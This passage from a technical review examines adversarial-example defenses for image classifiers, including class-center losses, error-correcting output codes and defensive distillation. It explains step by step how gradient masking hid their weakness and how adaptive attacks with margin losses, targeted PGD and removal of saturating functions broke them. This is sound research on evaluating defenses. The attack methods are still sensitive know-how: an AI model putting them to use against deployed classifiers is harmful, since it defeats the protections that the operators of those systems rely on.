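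The MNIST results also weaken the case for choosing codes by minimum distance. At a bound of 0.3, the optimized code kept 4.8% accuracy and the dense code kept 16.3%, even though the optimized code has the larger minimum distance (10 between every pair of codewords, against a range of 8 to 14 for the dense code). Gupta and Amin suggest that the best distances depend on which classes are hard to separate. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) learns the code from data.

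### Which codeword goes to which class

A designer still has to decide which codeword belongs to which class. Dietterich and Bakiri tried five random assignments on the pronunciation task and found no significant difference, with accuracies between 73.3% and 73.8%.

Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, tested all 3.6 million ways to assign ten codewords to ten classes. This was feasible because every assignment uses binary classifiers from the same set of a few hundred, one for each way of dividing the classes in two. With a random 8-bit code and linear classifiers on MNIST, accuracy ranged from about 77% for the worst assignment to 88.5% for the best. The best assignments gave similar codewords to similar classes. If cats and dogs share most of their bits, for example, few of the classifiers have to tell them apart, so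 the binary tasks are easier.

These are all accuracies on clean images. Giving similar codewords to similar classes is a weakness against an attacker, because the classes that the network already confuses most easily then have the fewest bits between them. Gupta and Amin therefore recommend larger distances between classes that are hard to separate. But this makes more of the binary tasks difficult, and an attacker can easily push an image across a binary classifier's decision boundary if the clean image is already close to it. A Hadamard code avoids this choice because every pair of codewords is equally far apart. In tests by Evron and colleagues, how codewords were assigned to classes made much less difference for such a code.

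## The opposing case: a new output layer leaves the features vulnerable

RBF units, fixed class centers and codewords all change how a classifier uses its features, but an attacker can alter the features themselves by changing the pixels from which the extractor $Z$ computes them. Skeptics conclude that the extractor determines how easy a classifier is to fool, and that a new output layer helps only if training with it produces a better extractor.

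An attacker who has the weights can also compute the features and optimize any objective on them, not just the training loss. In one attack that Tramèr and colleagues recommend, the attacker takes a picture of a cat and a real image from another class, say a dog, and perturbs the cat picture until its features at some inner layer match the dog's. This attack doesn't use the output layer. If the match is exact at the last feature layer, every output layer that labels the real dog correctly will also label the perturbed cat "dog".

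### Margin and Lipschitz constant

Let $m$ be the distance from an image's features to the nearest decision boundary in feature space. How far the features can move depends on the extractor's local Lipschitz constant $K$, the smallest number for which

$$\|Z(x+\delta) - Z(x)\| \le K\|\delta\|$$

for every perturbation $\delta$ up to some radius $r$. If $\|\delta\| < m/K$, the features move by less than $m$ and cannot reach the boundary. So no perturbation smaller than $m/K$ changes the label, provided that $m/K$ is at most $r$.

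In Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, $m$ is 7.45 for an image exactly on its center. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. The guarantee therefore covers the usual bound only if $K$ is below $7.45/1.74 \approx 4.3$, and $K$ does not appear in the MMC loss.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version of this result for class scores. They used a local constant because a good classifier changes little within large regions and sharply between them. A global constant mainly reflects the sharp transitions, which may be far from the image being classified. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave a version that treats the extractor and a linear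 head separately, as here. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents a bound of this form.

A small $m/K$ does not prove that an adversarial example exists nearby. For a small undefended network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the radius they could guarantee was about 80 times smaller than the perturbation the attack DeepFool needed. Roughly a factor of 40 came from their upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant, which they built up from bounds on the individual layers. So the formula shows that well-separated centers are no evidence of robustness unless $K$ is also known, but it cannot show that a class-center network is vulnerable.

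### Why moving the centers apart is not enough

Suppose a designer doubles every center in a trained class-center network, along with the weights and offsets of the extractor's last linear layer. All the distances between features and centers double, so every image keeps its nearest center, and the original and rescaled networks have the same adversarial examples. The margin $m$ doubles, but so does $K$, so $m/K$ stays the same.

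Training from scratch with larger centers does not avoid the problem. The doubled network has an MMC loss of

$$\tfrac12\|2z - 2\mu_y\|^2 = 4 \cdot \tfrac12\|z - \mu_y\|^2.$$

Doubling the outputs of any network for the small centers therefore gives a network for the large centers with four times the loss. Doing this to the best network for the small centers gives the best one for the large centers. In practice, the norm of the centers can still affect how well training goes, for example through weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

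The same thing can happen with codewords. If the second half of a code repeats the first, as in the 16-bit Hadamard code for eight of the ten classes, the network can copy its logits, and $m$ and $K$ both grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

Tight clusters don't limit $K$ either. The MMC loss depends only on where the extractor maps the training images, so it could be zero for all of them even if the extractor maps a slightly altered cat picture to the dog center. Two photographs of cats usually differ by far more than 8/255 at many pixels, so mapping both to the same center does not determine where the extractor maps other images within the attacker's bound around either one.

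No head can raise the guarantee $m/K$ beyond a limit set by the distance between classes. Suppose two training images from different classes are a distance $c$ apart, and $K$ holds along the line between them. Their features are at most $Kc$ apart with a boundary between them, so at least one of the images has $m/K \le c/2$. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that, for two classes, some function reaches this limit at every training image, with guarantees far better than those of certified defenses at the time. Robust features are therefore possible in principle. The paper attributes the weaker guarantees of those defenses to training methods that underfit, since larger networks and longer training barely improved the guarantees even on the training images.

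### What a head would have to change

A new head helps only if training with it produces an extractor with a larger $m/K$. Cross-entropy already raises the margin between scores, so Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty on the differences between the scores' gradients to keep the denominator small.

Tsuzuku and colleagues build the ratio into the loss. During training, they compute an upper bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its logits and add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every wrong logit, where $c$ is the perturbation size the network should withstand. The factor $\sqrt2$ accounts for a perturbation that lowers the true logit and raises a wrong one at the same time.

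For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, suppose $L = 2$ and $c = 0.5$. The method adds 1.41 to the two wrong logits, which gives 2, 2.41 and 1.41, so training treats the picture as an error. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 also doubles $L$, so the adjusted logits become 4, 4.83 and 2.83, and the picture still counts as an error. Since scaling up the logits doesn't help, training has to make the network less sensitive relative to its margin. If $c$ is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

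Another way to fix the scale is to constrain the weights directly. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) combines norm-constrained weights with a loss that requires a set gap between the true logit and the others. If $K$ is measured against the largest pixel change, a gap above $2K\epsilon$ is enough to keep the prediction unchanged, because the true logit can fall by $K\epsilon$ while a wrong one rises by the same amount. The paper gives the condition as $K\epsilon/2$, which is too small by a factor of four. According to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), such methods generally multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants and include the resulting guarantee in the loss. The RBF, class-center and codeword methods have no comparable term.

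### Defensive distillation

A well-known defense from 2015 had already shown how a change to the softmax can produce impressive results without making the network robust. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which works in four steps:

1. Train a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature $T$, such as 100.
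2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set $T$ back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels, at most 112, by a large amount. With $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy barely changed. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also worked against FGSM.

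Their explanation was that the gradient of the softmax output contains a factor of $1/T$, so a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. They expected the network to stay less sensitive after the temperature returned to 1, since the weights do not change, but noted that this needed further formal analysis.

That step fails because the factor of $1/T$ lowers the gradient only for fixed logits, and training at $T = 100$ compensates by making the logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, logits this large usually make the gradient round to zero, as in the model that Croce and Hein tested. Papernot and colleagues had measured an average gradient below $10^{-40}$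 for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with distillation and for 8 without it, and had mistaken this effect for robustness.

Distillation mostly enlarged the logits, as in the example with doubled centers. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and had to change 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

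A version of the original attack that bypassed the softmax and used the logits directly also failed, because it treated all changes to the logits as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities, but lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the label.

In their longer study of attack objectives, Carlini and Wagner used the margin loss and fooled distilled networks on every image they tried, under three different measures of perturbation size. They repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST and found, as Papernot and colleagues had, that the original attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose. With the new attack, the correlation between temperature and perturbation size was −0.05, so a higher temperature stopped the old attack without making the network more robust.

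Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one. Nearly all of them transferred once the ordinary network misclassified them by a wide enough margin, although the margin had to be about twice as wide as for transfer to a second ordinary network. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

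### Designing an attack for an unfamiliar defense

Athalye and colleagues found the same pattern in later defenses and grouped the causes of useless gradients into three types. A component may be non-differentiable or numerically unstable, the defense may be randomized, or the computation may be so deep that gradients vanish or explode. For a non-differentiable component, they run the real defense on the forward pass and replace the component with a similar smooth function only when computing the gradient.

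Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked, has a rationale similar to that of RBF units and also uses bit strings. It replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031 without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by using a smooth ramp in place of the encoding's steps. With adversarial training, the reported accuracy was 80%, but their attack lowered it to 30%, well below that of an adversarially trained network without the encoding.

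Tramèr and colleagues turned this experience into a general method. They first read the paper and source code for reasons the original evaluation might have missed adversarial examples. They then write a loss function for attacking the defense, choose a way to optimize it, and revise both after each failure. They stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail. If the defense is differentiable, they attack all of it at once. If it has many parts, they look for the one or two whose failure would defeat the whole defense.

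Much of the work is checking that a higher loss means a more successful attack. This was not true of the objectives used against softRmax or, in the untargeted case, against the MMC loss. If the loss is sound but its gradient is poor, they try an attack that uses only the network's scores or its decisions. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defenses, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

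Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness, and they do not claim that the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever". They conclude that anyone who claims such an improvement must support it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

### The defenders' reply

The best reply to the scaling argument is that it compares a network only with an enlarged copy of itself, which a network trained with the MMC loss is not when compared with one trained with cross-entropy. The loss determines every weight in the extractor, so it may well produce features with a larger $m/K$. Adversarial training shows that this can happen, since the network of Mądry and colleagues kept its ordinary softmax head and became more robust only because it learned different features. The MMC network's higher accuracy under random noise also suggests that its features are less sensitive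 in at least some directions.

This is a good reply, and algebra about the output layer can't refute it, because whether $m/K$ rises, and whether it rises enough, are empirical questions. Even defensive distillation seems to have helped a little. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean change that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach the easiest wrong class rose from 0.17 to 0.36 with distillation. Pang and colleagues reported about the same proportional gain for the MMC loss under the same kind of attack, from 0.07 to 0.17. But when the target was a randomly chosen wrong class, the largest change to any pixel of a distilled network's input averaged only 0.023. That is within the usual bound of 0.031, so distillation would still fail on a typical image.

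## Did class-center losses resist attack, or did the attacks fail to optimize?

The original attacks failed. In 2020 two groups attacked MMC networks again and reduced their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to practically zero at the usual perturbation bound, where Pang and colleagues had reported between 24.8% and 31.4%. One group did the same to a second class-center defense, the prototype conformity loss. The original attacks on MMC had mostly optimized the wrong objective, while those on the prototype conformity loss had used too few steps, which were also too small.

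### Aiming at the wrong centers

Tramèr and colleagues picked the MMC loss to represent all defenses that replace cross-entropy in training. They expected it to be a strong candidate because it strengthened an earlier defense by the group that developed MMC. When a defense changes the training loss, they always suspect first that cross-entropy has become a poor objective for the attacker, so they looked at the logits. In an MMC network, the logits are the negative distances from the features to the ten centers. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the other nine were near −200.

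This reminded them of defensive distillation, which had also inflated the logits, so they tried the same remedy and divided the logits by a large constant. Accuracy fell from 24% to 18%, which was far from breaking the defense, but rescaling shouldn't help an attack that already works properly.

They then dropped the softmax from the attack. An MMC network assigns an image to the nearest center, so an attacker can choose a wrong class $t$ and use PGD to minimize

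$$\|Z(x+\delta) - \mu_t\|^2.$$

Tramèr and colleagues ran this as a multi-targeted attack, once toward each wrong class center. With perturbations bounded at 0.031, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5%. The attack did not use the theory about sample density, which they describe as mostly unrelated to the defense.

This is a good objective because a low enough loss guarantees an error. Any two centers are 14.9 apart, so features within 7.45 of the dog center are more than 7.45 from every other center, and the network must classify the input as "dog". The untargeted objective that Pang and colleagues had used is inconsistent and does not provide this guarantee.

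If an image's features start exactly on their class center, they have to move at least 7.45 before the label changes. In Pang and colleagues' test with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the average successful change to the pixels had a length of only 0.17, which would put the feature extractor's local Lipschitz constant $K$ at about 44. For the margin to guarantee robustness at the usual bound, $K$ would have to be below 4.3. Training with the MMC loss separated the features of clean images well, but small changes to the pixels could still move those features from one cluster to another.

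### Why cross-entropy had no gradient to follow

The logits near −200 explain why attacks with cross-entropy did so badly. Suppose the logit of class $k$ is the negative squared distance, $s_k = -\|z - \mu_k\|^2$. Its gradient with respect to the features is $-2(z - \mu_k)$. If we put this into the gradient of the cross-entropy, the terms containing $z$ cancel, because the probabilities sum to one. What remains is

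$$2\sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(\mu_j - \mu_y).$$

Each term of the gradient points from the true center toward a wrong one, the direction an attacker wants, but is multiplied by the probability of that wrong class. When the features sit on the true center, the squared distance to every other center is 222.2, so each wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-222.2} \approx 3 \times 10^{-97}$. The whole gradient then has a length of about $6 \times 10^{-95}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the gradient as zero.

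The squared distance to a wrong center has no such factor. Its gradient is $2(z - \mu_t)$, which has length 29.8 at the same point.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic the tiny gradient would not weaken the attack, as Croce and Hein point out for cross-entropy in general. But once the computer rounds an entry to zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack leaves that pixel unchanged.

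Not every image has features exactly on a center. If the features lie a fraction $u$ of the way from the true center to a wrong one, the two logits differ by $222.2\,(1 - 2u)$. The wrong class's exponential rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic unless this gap is below about 104, which requires $u$ to be above 0.27. Cross-entropy therefore gives PGD a nonzero gradient only if the features start that far toward another class or a random starting point puts them there.

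Croce and Hein's measurements agree with this. They attacked the released 110-layer MMC network, which has a clean accuracy of 93.5%, using 100 steps of PGD with five restarts and a bound of 8/255. With a step size of a quarter of the bound, accuracy was 85.7% when the attack maximized cross-entropy and 0.54% when it maximized the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues had left readers to test whether the margin loss would also defeat the defense, and these results show that it does. AutoAttack lowered the same network's accuracy to 0.00%.

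The derivation assumes squared distances, but Tramèr and colleagues write the logits with unsquared distances. Without the square, the gap would be only 14.9 and the probability of a wrong class about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily. Their formula is probably missing the square, because unsquared distances between these centers could not produce logits near −200, while squared distances of up to 222 fit well. Tramèr and colleagues also omit the square from the MMC loss itself, where Pang and colleagues clearly include it. The squared form of the logits is still an inference. If the logits also contained a factor of one half, the gap would be 111 and the exponential would still round to zero.

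### Why rescaling was not enough

Dividing the logits by 100 shrinks the gap from 222 to 2.2. The true class then has a probability of 0.51 and each wrong class has about 0.05, so the gradient is no longer zero. Cross-entropy still worked less well than the squared distance, lowering accuracy only to 18%.

Part of the reason may be the direction of the rescaled gradient. When an image's features lie on its class center, all nine wrong classes have the same probability, and the nine terms of the gradient add up to a push directly away from the true center. The rescaled attack therefore starts by moving the features toward the origin, where all ten centers are equally far away. They must travel 10 units in that direction before the true class loses its lead, but only 7.45 units if they move toward a single wrong center.

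It is also unclear how Tramèr and colleagues got their starting figure of 24%. The context suggests an attack with cross-entropy on the original logits, but Croce and Hein measured 86% accuracy under that attack, though their network may have been deeper. The 24% is close to the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues reported for their untargeted attack with the MMC loss. If it is that figure, the drop to 18% compares attacks with different objectives, so it does not isolate the effect of rescaling.

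### Two evaluations with nearly the same objective

Tramèr and colleagues write that the defense had no analysis of adaptive attacks and that the original evaluation maximized cross-entropy. But Pang and colleagues ran PGD on the MMC loss itself, and their paper has a section on adaptive attacks. In an experiment on MNIST with two-dimensional features, they also plotted the path of an attacked image and found that the MMC objectives moved it much more efficiently than cross-entropy did. Tramèr and colleagues cite the paper as a 2020 publication, but they may have read an earlier version.

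The disagreement matters because both results came from effectively the same objective. Pang and colleagues' targeted attack used half the squared distance to a wrong center, and the factor of one half does not affect PGD. They measured 26.6% accuracy, but the same objective later brought accuracy below 0.5%.

| | Pang and colleagues, targeted attack | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Half the squared distance to a wrong center | Squared distance to a wrong center |
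| Wrong centers tried per image | Apparently one | All nine |
| Bound | 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 | 0.031 |
| Steps | 50 | Not stated |
| Step size | 2/255 | Not stated |
| Random restarts | Several | Not stated |
| Accuracy | 26.6% | Under 0.5% |

The bounds are almost equal, and the small difference favors the attack by Pang and colleagues. They saw no further drop after 100 or 200 steps, so the number of steps is also an unlikely explanation. Restarts could account for some of the difference in results. Pang and colleagues say they repeated each experiment to make the results reliable, which could mean they averaged over the runs instead of counting an image as misclassified if any run succeeded.

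The most plausible explanation is the number of wrong centers tried. If an attack tries one randomly chosen wrong class per image and 26.6% of the images keep their label, then an average of 2.4 of the nine wrong classes would fail for each image. An attacker who tries all nine needs only one to work. The nine outcomes are not independent, since some images are harder to attack than others, so the share of images that survive every run could lie anywhere between zero and 26.6%. If the outcomes were independent, the share would be $0.266^9$, or about seven in a million. The two results are compatible, and only the attack on all nine classes measures how often an attacker can cause some error.

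Pang and colleagues' results with Carlini and Wagner's attack depend heavily on the choice of target. On the CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed an average change of 0.34 to reach a given wrong class but only 0.17 to reach any wrong class. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.37 and 0.085. Pang and colleagues explain that having more classes makes it easier to cause some error and harder to cause a particular one. The same reasoning applies to their PGD results, but they still took those as evidence of robustness. Their untargeted PGD attack could have corrected for this if it had used the margin loss.

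The MMC loss may still have had a small real effect. Aiming the targeted attack at a single wrong class was enough to reduce an ordinary softmax network's accuracy to 1% or less, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change of only 0.12 to reach a given class in that network, compared with 0.34 for MMC. So each wrong class seems harder to reach in an MMC network. But both distances are far below the usual bound, and at that bound the advantage almost disappeared.

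Tramèr and colleagues do not say which of the thirteen groups never replied, so their paper does not show whether Pang and colleagues accepted the result.

### The prototype conformity loss

The second class-center defense differs from MMC in several ways. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, keep cross-entropy and an ordinary softmax head, let training move the centers, and apply their loss at several depths of the network. For an image of class $y$ in a ten-class problem, the prototype conformity loss is

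$$\|z - c_y\| - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j \neq y}\big(\|z - c_j\| + \|c_y - c_j\|\big),$$

where $c_k$ is the learned center of class $k$. The first term pulls the features toward their own center, and the second pushes them away from the others. The third pushes the centers apart, which MMC does not need because its centers never move.

The loss has no lower limit. If all features lie on their centers and every pair of centers is a distance $\Delta$ apart, the loss is $-2\Delta$. Doubling all the features and centers lowers it to $-4\Delta$. As with larger MMC centers, this does not make any image harder to attack.

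Mustafa and colleagues justify the loss with what they call the adversarial polytope of an image, the set of all features that an attacker can reach from it within the bound. They argue that a margin of more than $2\lambda$ between the closest images of different classes guarantees robustness, where $\lambda$ is the largest distance from the middle of this set to its edge. This is essentially the argument from the margin and the Lipschitz constant, since $K$ limits how large $\lambda$ can be. Like MMC, the loss increases the distance between classes but contains nothing to keep $\lambda$ small.

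For CIFAR-10, they trained a 110-layer residual network with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with the combined loss for another 300. They added the new loss at three places near the end of the network, using small branches that map intermediate features to fewer dimensions. Clean accuracy was 90.45%. Under PGD with a bound of 0.03 and no adversarial training, accuracy rose from 0.01% without the loss to 13.6% with the loss at one layer, 20.7% at two and 27.2% at all three. With adversarial training added, they reported 46.7%.

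Their PGD attack took ten steps of a tenth of the bound each, which is very little. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the allowed range only if all ten steps go the same way, and one step in the wrong direction leaves it at 80% of the bound or less. PGD also begins from a random point, and a pixel that starts near one edge would need about twenty steps to reach the other.

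Mustafa and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which maximized the sum of cross-entropy and their own prototype conformity loss. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 27.2% to 27.09%. But this attack had the same short schedule, and the prototype conformity loss is a poor objective for an attack because it compares the distance to the true center with the average distance to the wrong ones, while an error requires only one wrong center to be closer.

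For example, suppose the centers form the same simplex as in MMC, and ignore the third term, which the attacker cannot change. If the features are near the middle of the simplex but slightly closer to the true center, the loss is about 0 and the nearest-center classification is correct. If they are just past the halfway point between the true center and one wrong center, the classification is wrong but the loss is about −4.85. Maximizing this loss therefore favors the first point, even though only the second is misclassified.

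### Checks for gradient masking that did not catch the failure

Mustafa and colleagues gave three reasons to think that their defense does not mask gradients:

- Iterative attacks did more damage than the one-step attack FGSM, which left 67.7% accuracy.
- White-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones. PGD images made on a different network left 76.4%.
- Accuracy fell as the bound grew, and eventually reached zero.

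A defense without masking should produce all three observations. But the first two show only that a weak PGD attack was stronger than even weaker ones, and the third is little evidence of accuracy at the relevant bound.

Croce and Hein tested a released 110-layer network trained with this loss, which had a clean accuracy of 89.16%. They list its reported accuracy under attack as 32.32%, so it is probably not the network that scored 27.2%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.28%.

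Their comparison of losses and step sizes shows what the original attacks missed. The table gives the accuracy (%) of both class-center networks under PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and a bound $\epsilon$ of 8/255.

| Loss used by the attack | Step size | MMC | Prototype conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\epsilon/10$ | 85.72 | 17.04 |
| Cross-entropy | $\epsilon/4$ | 85.73 | 13.79 |
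| Cross-entropy | $2\epsilon$ | 85.67 | 4.39 |
| Margin loss | $\epsilon/10$ | 1.88 | 18.27 |
| Margin loss | $\epsilon/4$ | 0.54 | 14.75 |
| Margin loss | $2\epsilon$ | 1.42 | 4.42 |

An attack's success against MMC depends almost entirely on the loss it uses. Against the prototype conformity loss, cross-entropy and the margin loss perform about equally well, but step size matters. With the $\epsilon/10$ steps that Mustafa and colleagues used, even 100 steps and five restarts leave about four times as many images correctly classified as steps of $2\epsilon$.

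A step of $2\epsilon$ is normally a bad choice because it is as wide as the whole allowed range. Each step puts every pixel with a nonzero gradient at one edge of that range, so the attack never tries values in between for those pixels. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such steps as an informed random search, and found it did much worse than smaller steps on most networks. Where it does better, they suspect that the defense has made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps. This is also gradient masking, but with misleading gradients instead of zero gradients.

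The individual attacks in AutoAttack gave very different pictures of the two networks.

| Attack | MMC | Prototype conformity |
|---|---|---|
| PGD variant with cross-entropy | 89.48 | 8.16 |
| PGD variant with targeted DLR loss | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Square Attack | 35.82 | 33.91 |
| All four combined | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that does not use gradients, left both networks slightly above the accuracy their designers had claimed (31.4% for the MMC network and 32.32% for the other). A random search with 5,000 queries can expose a defense when it succeeds, but its failure is weak evidence that adversarial examples are rare. These results alone therefore do not show that the gradient attacks were working or that the claims were about right.

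The same evaluation included the network with radial units that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had reported at 64.25% accuracy on MNIST. Croce and Hein retrained it and attacked it at the same bound of 0.3. PGD with cross-entropy left about 20% accuracy, and PGD with the margin loss left 0.00% at all three step sizes. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, also reduced accuracy to 0.00%, so it would have been enough to refute the claim for this network.

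## Did error-correcting codes resist attack?

Error-correcting codes did not resist attack. Tramèr and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Verma and Swami's ensemble from the reported 57% to below 5% at the usual perturbation bound of 0.031. A curve in Verma and Swami's paper, which they took as evidence of robustness, was already a warning sign.

### One curve, two readings

The curve plots accuracy under PGD against the perturbation bound. On MNIST, accuracy drops sharply around a bound of 0.5 and approaches zero at larger bounds. Verma and Swami called this "crucial evidence" that their method has "genuine robustness" and does not rely on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that accuracy was still nearly 40% at a bound of 0.5, and took that as a clear sign of masking.

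Tramèr and colleagues are right, because at a bound of 0.5 an attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square. This limits accuracy to 10% when ten classes are equally common, and to about 11% on the MNIST test set, where the most common digit makes up that share of the images.

Verma and Swami drew the curve from 200 test images, so 40% means that the network still classified about 80 of them correctly under attack. The network would give a plain grey square the same label every time, so even if 30 of the 200 images showed that digit, PGD must have failed on at least 50 images that could have been misclassified simply by replacing them with the grey square.

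Verma and Swami rightly cite the grey image as a reason to expect a drop in accuracy near 0.5. At a bound of 0.49, the attacker can only fade black and white to 0.49 and 0.51, and a classifier could still read the digit. But accuracy must fall to about 10% by the time the bound reaches 0.5, and theirs did not. Tramèr and colleagues ask for slightly too much when they say it should have reached 0% there. Many classifiers do fall to 0% at much smaller bounds, but the grey image alone doesn't force this, since a classifier that labels it "three" may still get every three right.

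On masking, Verma and Swami cite the evaluation checklist by Carlini and colleagues. One item is to extend the curve until the attack succeeds on every image, which Verma and Swami more or less did. Another is to check that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing at high distortion. The checklist gives no figure for high distortion, but we can get one from the grey image.

A curve that passed both checks would still have been weak evidence of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defense called Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network. The defense shows none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, yet it fails against an attack that averages the gradient over the noise.

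The warning sign came from MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues report their attack on CIFAR-10. Verma and Swami's curve for CIFAR-10 stops at a bound of 0.3. At that bound, an attack cannot turn an image grey if it contains even one black pixel, so the same test could not have revealed a problem with the CIFAR-10 results. The grey-image argument also shows only that an attack failed, not why. PGD with too few steps, or steps that are too small, could also leave 40% accuracy, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code to find the reason.

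### Where the gradient disappears

The implementation first passes each bit's logit through a saturating function, which flattens out for large inputs, then takes a logarithm and passes the result to a softmax. The attack adds another logarithm because it maximizes cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues call this chain "exceptionally numerically unstable" and suspected that it was causing the problem.

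On paper, the first logarithm and the softmax cancel. If $h_k$ is the inner product of the network's output with the codeword of class $k$, then

$$\frac{e^{\log h_k}}{\sum_j e^{\log h_j}} = \frac{h_k}{\sum_j h_j},$$

which is the decoder that Verma and Swami describe. The detour was probably a way to supply standard attack software with the logits it expects. It changes no prediction, but it does change what a computer gets when it calculates the gradient.

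Suppose a network with 16-bit codewords classifies a picture as a cat with very high confidence. Every logit is +10 or −10, with signs that match the cat codeword. The table shows the scores for cat and dog at each step of the chain.

| Operation | Cat | Dog | Slope used for the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh of each logit | 16 bits match | 8 bits match | 8 × 10⁻⁹, which the computer rounds to 0 |
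| Inner product with the codeword | 16 | 0 | +1 or −1 for each bit |
| Logarithm | 2.77 | −∞ | 1/16 for cat, infinite for dog |
| Softmax, then cross-entropy | probability 1, loss 0 | probability 0 | 0 for both |

To find the gradient for one bit, the computer multiplies the slopes in the table from bottom to top. The softmax and cross-entropy together contribute a zero. For dog, the next slope is infinite, and zero times infinity is undefined, so the computer returns an error value. Programmers usually avoid this by adding a small constant before taking the logarithm. But even if this produces a usable number, the computer then multiplies it by the slope of the tanh, which is zero, so the bit's gradient is zero.

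The true gradient is small but not zero. If five other classes differ from cat in this bit, moving the logit toward them raises the loss at a rate of about $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a value this small would have been enough.

How often this happens depends on the size of the logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 9, but at a logit of 3 its slope is still 0.01, which is usable. Tramèr and colleagues describe the code with zeros and ones and the logistic function, while the network with 57.4% reported accuracy uses tanh and codewords of −1 and +1. The logistic function also saturates, but rounds to 1 only above about 17. Tramèr and colleagues do not report the size of the logits or test each operation separately, so their results do not show how much of the masking came from saturation and how much from the logarithm.

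A later experiment suggests that the chain as a whole explains most of the reported robustness. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, built a similar 16-bit ensemble in which four feature extractors serve four bits each. They left out the logarithm and trained each bit with a loss that stops increasing the logit once it passes 1, well before tanh saturates. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.4%, compared with the 51.5% that Verma and Swami had reported for their 16-bit ensemble. The networks differed, and Philippon and Gagné's attack ran for 200 steps, so some of the gap may have other causes.

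### From 57% to under 5%

Tramèr and colleagues removed the saturating function and the logarithm from the copy of the network that they used to compute gradients. They also replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. The score of class $k$ is then the inner product of its codeword $C_k$ with the raw logits $s$. For a wrong class $t$, the attacker increases

$$s \cdot (C_t - C_y) = 2\sum_{i:\, C_{t,i} \neq C_{y,i}} C_{t,i}\, s_i.$$

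The sum covers only the bits in which the two codewords differ. For dog in the cat example, it has eight terms of −10, which gives a margin of −160. The margin now has a slope of 2 or −2 with respect to each of these logits, however large the logit is, so the attack can follow the gradient from the start. This brought accuracy below 20% at a bound of 0.031.

The remaining images may have survived partly because this objective is inconsistent with the real decoder. Suppose the attack pushes one of the eight logits to 100 in dog's favor and leaves the other seven at 10 in cat's favor. The margin is then $2 \times (100 - 70) = 60$, so the attack appears to have succeeded. But the decoder limits each bit to a single vote, so with only one wrong bit out of 16, it still outputs "cat".

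Tramèr and colleagues then made three additions:
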